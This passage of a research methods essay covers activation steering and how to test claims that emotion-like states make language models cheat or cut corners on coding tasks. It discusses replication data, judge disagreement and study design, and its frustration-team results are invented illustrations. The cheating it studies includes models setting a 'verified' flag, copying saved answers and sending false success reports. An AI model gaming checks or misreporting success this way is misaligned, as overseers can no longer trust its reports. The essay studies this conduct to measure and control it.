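| Set a variable that marks the solution as verified | 26% | 4% | 31% | 44% |
| Copy answers from a saved file | 46% | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| Send a false report of success to a server | 56% | not tested | not tested | 43% |

In the first task, steering towards "calm and confident" raised cheating from 26% to 44%. With 50 answers per condition, a gap this large would occur about 6% of the time if the vector had no effect. In the other two tasks, the same vector at the same strength lowered cheating, and the fall from 46% to 8% is much too large to be chance.

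Either an increase or a decrease in cheating is easy to explain afterwards. A confident model might cheat more because it is less worried about getting caught, and a calm model might cheat less because it feels less pressure to avoid shutdown. A researcher who chose between these explanations after seeing the results could claim support from any of the three tasks. If the researcher had instead predicted in advance that calm would reduce cheating, the first task would count against the theory, while the other two would count against a predicted increase. Predicting the direction in advance also lowers the risk of a false positive, as the last two columns of the table on settings show.

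On the second task, cheating fell whether the author steered towards calm or towards desperation, so the cause may be the disturbance from steering rather than the emotion. A random vector of equal length could have tested this, but the experiment's seven conditions did not include one. The author acknowledges that the effects differ between tasks and rejects the idea that emotion affects cheating uniformly.

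The choice of judge matters at least as much. In a follow-up experiment on the first task, both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same answers:

| Judge | No steering | Calm and confident, +0.15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 53% | −27 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 57% | +24 points |

Steering reduced cheating according to one judge's labels and increased it according to the other's. On a separate sample of 100 answers, the two judges' agreement about cheating was only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment was designed to test something else, its write-up does not make this comparison, and some conditions had as few as 30 answers. But the conflicting results show why a team should choose its judge before seeing the results and check that judge against human labels.

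In earlier versions of the experiment, the cheating rate for "calm and confident" was 47% with 15 answers and 28% with 50. The author treats the later figure of 44% as replacing the 28%, because the prompts, vectors and judging had changed. That may be right, but readers can't know whether the author would still have preferred the later version if the earlier rate had been 44% and the later one 28%.

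The calm and confident vectors were nearly at right angles in the first set of stories, with a cosine of 0.11, but their cosine was 0.88 in the larger set behind the table. The author explains this by saying that both vectors had come to represent pleasantness. If so, "calm and confident" may be a misleading name for the state.

The post also describes a more successful replication. A vector made from stories about authorized and unauthorized actions raised cheating on one task by 18 points between its lowest and highest strengths, and a vector from a second set of stories raised it by 32. A third set, in which the paired stories had matching emotional tones, raised it by only 3 points. The author thinks the stricter matching removed too much of the authorization signal, but emotional tone may have caused part of the effect in the other two sets. The 3-point estimate is also uncertain, with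 a 95% interval from −10 to 17 points.

Another effect disappeared when the author repeated the test. The first authorization vector had seemed to raise cheating by 14 points on a task that involved adding a false record to a database, based on 30 answers per condition. The difference was zero with 100 longer answers per condition.

### What one model can show

Fifty answers to one prompt give little evidence of how a model responds to other prompts, as the different results for the three ways of cheating show. A thousand versions of one story that differ only in names and numbers are not much better evidence, because they all share whatever is peculiar about that story.

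Testing more prompts doesn't make up for testing only one model either. If the effect of steering differs between models, the typical error in an estimate of the average effect across models is

√(V/k + W/(kn))

where k is the number of models, n is the number of prompts for each, V is the variance of the true effect between models, and W is the variance between prompts within a model. Suppose the effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so V = 100, and between prompts with one of 50, so W = 2,500. A team can afford 1,000 prompts in total:

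| Design | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1,000 prompts | √(100 + 2.5) | 10.1 points |
| 10 models, 100 prompts each | √(10 + 2.5) | 3.5 points |

With one model, even a million prompts could not bring the error below 10 points. The formula also assumes that the team samples models independently. Models from one family share much of their design and training data, so ten Llama models provide less information about language models in general than ten models from different families.

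Whether a result needs to be repeated in other models depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how steering affects its own model needs to test only that model. One model is also enough to show that an effect is possible, or to refute a claim that it happens in every model. But "frustration drives corner-cutting in coding models" is a claim about many models. A team that has tested only one can name that model instead, or repeat the experiment in others, as Lederman and Mahowald did with concept injection.

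When a vector fails in the second model, the team has to ask, as the psychologists did, whether it failed to induce the state, perhaps because the best layer is different there, or induced the state without affecting corner-cutting. Building a new vector from the second model's own activations and repeating the manipulation check would help answer this. If the team instead searches for a layer where corner-cutting rises, it will probably find one, for the reasons in the table on settings.

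## How should a study be designed to support a claim about a model's own mechanism?

The "frustration" team already has a vector that raises corner-cutting from 12% to 41%. To support claim 4, that failed tests frustrate the model and that this frustration makes it cut corners, the team needs a new study built around natural runs. It can avoid adjusting the study to get the answer it wants by making most of its choices before it steers anything. All of the team's results below are invented.

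### Fix the predictions first

The team writes down three predictions: failing the tests will raise the reading along the vector, adding the vector will increase corner-cutting, and lowering the reading after failed tests will reduce corner-cutting.

Each prediction should state the direction of the expected effect, because a steering vector can have the opposite effect. *Under Pressure* (2026) includes a pilot test of two small models. In the larger one, a "pressure" vector raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 44.8%. In the smaller one, the pressure vector lowered the probability from 15.8% to 11.8%, and the calm vector raised it to 27.2%. The test used only four prompts, so neither pattern is reliable.

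Lin and Liu would also ask the team to number its assumptions and say what finding would count against each. One assumption here is that the vector affects corner-cutting only through frustration. If a vector for terseness affected corner-cutting just as much, that would count against this assumption.

The team then decides how to score the answers, using hidden tests and a sample of human labels, and sets aside 1,000 programming tasks until every setting is final. It picks tasks on which the unsteered model cuts corners only sometimes, since a rate near 0% or 100% could hide an effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study that switched off parts of GPT-2 Small, lists room for the measured result to change, matched controls and fresh data among its conditions for treating a result as causal.

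### Build the vector from unrelated text

The team builds the new vector from diary entries about late trains and broken appliances, 200 frustrated and 200 calm, with similar topics, lengths and slang. None mentions programming or giving up. The team then tests the vector on customer emails and film dialogue, where frustrated texts should score higher than calm, sad or frightened ones. It chooses the layer that does best on these texts, without using any data on corner-cutting.

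Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, chose layers in a similar way. They wanted to know whether two Qwen models use emotion directions when they judge a text as positive or negative. They ranked layers by how well the directions worked for recognizing emotions in two other datasets, using the worse of the two results for each layer, and ignored accuracy on the sentiment task.

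### Induce the state with ordinary prompts

The team now needs ordinary input that produces the state. In one version of each task, the model's first attempt fails the tests. In the other, it passes and the user asks for a second solution, so both versions contain an attempt, test results and a new request. The team takes the reading just before the model begins its next answer, because a later reading might reflect corner-cutting that had already started.

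Two more prompts help show what the reading means. One contains a transcript in which *another* programmer's tests fail. If the reading rises just as much, it probably tracks failure as a topic. In the other prompt, no test fails, but the user keeps changing the requirements, which would frustrate most people. If frustration is the cause, this prompt should raise both the reading and corner-cutting.

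### Steer no further than the prompts do

Suppose failed tests raise the reading by 5 units on average. The team adds 5 units of the vector to runs with passed tests and checks whether corner-cutting rises about as much as it does after failed tests. Testing at 10 units isn't a substitute, because a vector may do almost nothing at the size that occurs naturally, as Shih and colleagues found. The team also checks individual runs, since adding 5 units to a reading that is already high could push it beyond anything the prompts produce.

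Mishra and colleagues proved that even a steering vector of the right size won't reproduce a natural activation exactly. The team running the study therefore repeats the test while keeping later neurons within their natural ranges, to catch the more obvious hidden pathways through which steering could produce the effect.

The controls are 50 random vectors and vectors for fear, haste and terseness, all added at the same strengths. Using many random vectors matters. Khan and colleagues steered with changes of 1% to 5% of the activation's length, and their direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions affected sentiment judgements less than the strongest of 50 random directions did. Its effect was larger only after they removed patterns common in neutral text.

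### Take the state away

So far the team has only added the vector. To find out whether the model depends on the state, it lowers the reading after failed tests to r, the average reading after passed tests. For a vector v of length one, the edit is

h' = h − (h · v − r)v

If the reading is 7 and r is 2, this subtracts 5 units. Removing the direction completely would set the reading to 0, a value the model might never have.

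The edit might also reduce corner-cutting for reasons unrelated to failed tests, so the team applies it to both versions of the task and calculates

shrinkage = fall after failed tests − fall after passed tests

The study then repeats the edit in random directions, with changes of the same size. Khan and colleagues show how to match sizes when removing several directions at once. Their eight emotion directions span seven dimensions. Removing these can change an activation more than removing seven random dimensions does, so for each text they removed only enough of the emotion dimensions to match the size of the random change.

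On 600 tweets, removing the emotion dimensions lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than the matched random removal did, and the larger model's by 1.10 points more. Both differences remained significant after a correction for eight comparisons. On 600 sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after the correction. Khan and colleagues conclude that the results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism, since the directions may share general information about sentiment. The evidence for such a mechanism would have looked stronger without the matched controls and the second dataset.

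*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, points out that a removal result also applies only to the kind of input tested.

Finally, the team repeats the study with new tasks and five other models. It builds a new vector for each model and measures that model's natural change, but keeps the original predictions. The GPT-2 study shows why repeating a study is useful. Switching off five attention heads had a larger effect than switching off random ones, and this result held on new data. But the evidence that the heads mattered more for the target task than for arithmetic was weak in the main run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a planned rerun (p = 0.274).

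### Two possible outcomes

Each percentage below is the share of tasks on which the model cuts corners. The edited runs are ones in which the tests passed, except in rows that mention failed tests or changed requirements.

| Measurement | Supports claim 4 | Supports only claim 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tests, no edit | 12% | 12% |
| Failed tests, no edit | 30% | 30% |
| Rise in reading after failed tests | 5 units | 0.5 units |
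| Rise in reading when another programmer's tests fail | 0.5 units | 0.4 units |
| Changed requirements, no edit | 20%, reading up 3 units | 20%, reading up 0.3 units |
| Vector added, 10 units | 41% | 41% |
| Vector added, same size as the rise after failed tests | 26% | 13% |
| Strongest of 50 random vectors, 10 units | 16% | 16% |
| Strongest related vector, 10 units | 19% (haste) | 39% (terseness) |
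| Failed tests, reading set back to r | 17% | 29% |
| Passed tests, reading set to r | 12% | 12% |
| Failed tests, random edit of the same size | 29% | 30% |
| Other models in which setting the reading back worked | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A study that only added 10 units of the vector would report the same result in both cases, a rise from 12% to 41%.

In the middle column, failed tests raise corner-cutting by 18 points. Adding the natural amount of the vector produces 14 of those points, and setting the reading back removes 13. With 1,000 tasks per condition, the effect would rarely shrink by more than about 5 points by chance. The two estimates come from opposite edits in different runs, so their agreement is hard to explain if the vector's effect is only an artifact. The results for changed requirements also fit, since a rise of 3 units at 2.9 points per unit predicts a corner-cutting rate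 of about 21%, and the team observes 20%.

The team could then write that, in this model and on these tasks, failed tests increase corner-cutting mostly through a state that resembles frustration more than fear, haste or terseness. About 5 of the 18 points of that increase have other causes. The state might still be something the team didn't test, such as an expectation that the task is impossible, and the result doesn't show that the model feels anything. The team shouldn't write about "coding models" in general, because one of the other models failed the test.

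In the right-hand column, failed tests barely change the reading, and restoring it to its earlier level has almost no effect, so the model cuts corners after failed tests for some other reason. Steering with the vector at 10 units still makes the model cut corners, but so does steering toward terseness, so the team can't attribute even the steering effect to frustration.

The removal test can look stronger or weaker depending on how the team summarizes it. Barez and colleagues propose a necessity score, the share of a behaviour that disappears when researchers remove a component. For the middle column, that score is 1 − 17/30, or 0.43. But the model cuts corners on 12% of tasks even after passing the tests, and claim 4 is about the 18 points above that rate. The removal eliminates 13 of those 18 points, or 0.72. The team should report both figures.

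### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adding v changes behaviour | A difference between steered and unsteered runs on new prompts, at settings chosen beforehand | No difference on new prompts |
| 2. It does so through the named concept | A larger effect than random and related vectors, and checks of the concept that don't read v | A related vector, such as terseness, explains the effect |
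| 3. The edited state is one the model can be in naturally | Ordinary prompts move the reading as far, and the effect survives when later neurons stay in their natural ranges | No ordinary prompt comes close, or the effect depends on unnatural activity |
| 4. The model uses that state in natural runs | Evidence for claims 2 and 3, a natural cause that raises the reading, and a weaker effect of that cause when the reading is set back | The natural cause doesn't move the reading, or setting it back makes no difference |

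Results in the third column can be misleading. For claim 3, researchers may not have found the right prompt. For claim 4, a second state may have produced the effect instead, as in the "either one is enough" case. Before giving up a claim that has passed the other tests, the team could reset both states at once.

### Steering along a curve

The team's method of editing activations treats more frustration as a larger move in a straight line. If the model's natural states lie along a curve, a straight-line edit of the right size can still move the activations off that curve.

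Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the seven possible answers form a loop in the order of the week. The researchers averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with one point after another along the curve. For comparison, they did the same along a straight line between the same two endpoints.

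If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass 0.22 from the centre, far from every natural activation. In the experiment, straight paths often made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. Along the curve, the probability moved through Tuesday and then Wednesday. Across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs were on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones along the curve than along straight paths.

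Some of this success is expected, because the curve passes near the average activation for "Tuesday", which should produce "Tuesday". Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a more informative search in the other direction, specifying a natural sequence of outputs and looking for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path they found matched the curve with a score of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line, where 1 is perfect.

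The "frustration" team could fit a curve through the average activations after zero, one, two and more failed tests. They would have to assume that frustration grows with each failure, whereas the order of the weekdays is known. Wurgaft and colleagues studied only the next token and have not tried the method on refusal or flattery. They also changed answers directly, while claim 4 is about changing an intermediate state that affects a later answer.

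### Pulling edited activations back

When researchers don't know the shape of the natural states, they can train a second model to learn it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, the kind of system that generates images by removing noise, on one billion activations from ordinary web text. To correct a steered activation, they first mix it with random noise:

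noisy activation = (1 − t) × steered activation + t × noise

They first rescale the activations so that the noise is of comparable size, and they set t to 0.5. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. Because it has learned what natural activations look like, it tends to fill in the lost detail with natural values. Enough of the steered activation remains to preserve the concept.

In tests with 500 directions in Llama 8B and three personality traits, the correction made the text more fluent at the same concept strength. One uncorrected example kept repeating "the determination of the method", while the corrected version was a readable sentence about testing. In a smaller model, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation.

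The correction complicates a claim about mechanism because the final edit is no longer the vector the researchers chose. The diffusion model may weaken the frustration or add whatever usually accompanies it in web text. The researchers would have to measure the reading again after the correction and correct the control vectors in the same way. They should also correct some unsteered activations, since the correction loses information even there and makes the language model slightly worse at predicting text.

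Luo and colleagues correct each token's activation separately, at one layer, without reference to the original activation. Every corrected activation could therefore look natural by itself and still be wrong for its prompt or the tokens around it.

### Finding the parts that carry the effect

The methods above start from an edit. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, by Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), starts from a difference between two prompts and looks for the attention heads that carry it into a long answer. For example, one prompt asks the model to discuss time in prose and the other in verse. The researchers save both answers, then rerun the prose prompt with one head's output copied from the verse run. They score the head by

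log probability of the verse answer − log probability of the prose answer

The score covers the whole answer, so it doesn't depend on a single telling word. Converting it to an effect would mean subtracting a baseline, which is the same difference measured without the copied output. The baseline is the same for every head, so omitting it doesn't change the ranking.

The researchers tested the method on refusal, flattery and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over many settings, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen this way, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with random heads. On new datasets, the best methods from the first tests succeeded 10–30% of the time at reducing flattery and 20–80% of the time for verse, depending on the model.

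The "frustration" team could compare runs with failed and passed tests, find the heads that make a corner-cutting answer more likely, and check whether those heads raise the reading along its vector. This would connect the vector to a natural cause. The team should use several answers for each task, because with only one, a head that merely carries an apology for the failed tests could also score well.

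But successful steering wouldn't confirm that the team had found the right heads. In one of the flattery tests, steering a random 3% of heads worked every time. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that steering all the heads sometimes worked as well as steering the selected ones.

### Is this too strict for exploratory work?

Researchers exploring a new model might object that they would never find anything if every vector had to pass all these tests. The full study does require a lot of resources, with 1,000 tasks in dozens of conditions and then five more models. Barez and colleagues concede that a thorough evaluation may take too many resources for large studies and that thresholds for success can be arbitrary.

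But exploratory work doesn't have to make claim 4. A paper can report that a vector raised corner-cutting and suggest frustration as a hypothesis. Lin and Liu apply their disclosure rules only to papers that use causal language. They ask authors to state the assumptions their experiments already depend on, not to adopt a particular statistical method, and they acknowledge that these disclosure sections could become boilerplate.

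Researchers can also start with the simplest experiment, which is to measure how far failed tests move the reading. This takes two sets of ordinary runs and no steering. In the second outcome, the team would have seen a warning sign in the rise of only 0.5 units before running any other experiments. A negative result shouldn't end the search, though, because the team may have built a poor vector for a state that exists.

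### If the vector is only for control

An engineer who wants less corner-cutting could subtract the vector without caring what it represents. This requires only claim 1 and tests for side effects. Steering all heads can work as well as steering selected ones, so control doesn't always require knowing where a behaviour comes from.

The engineer is still predicting that the vector will keep working after release. Joshi and colleagues cite similar predictions that failed. For example, some edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when someone rephrased the question.

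Knowing the mechanism helps with inputs that the engineer can't test. In the second outcome, for instance, subtracting the vector might reduce corner-cutting only because it makes the model write longer code. That fix would work until the model was given a task where the shortcut takes more code than the honest solution.
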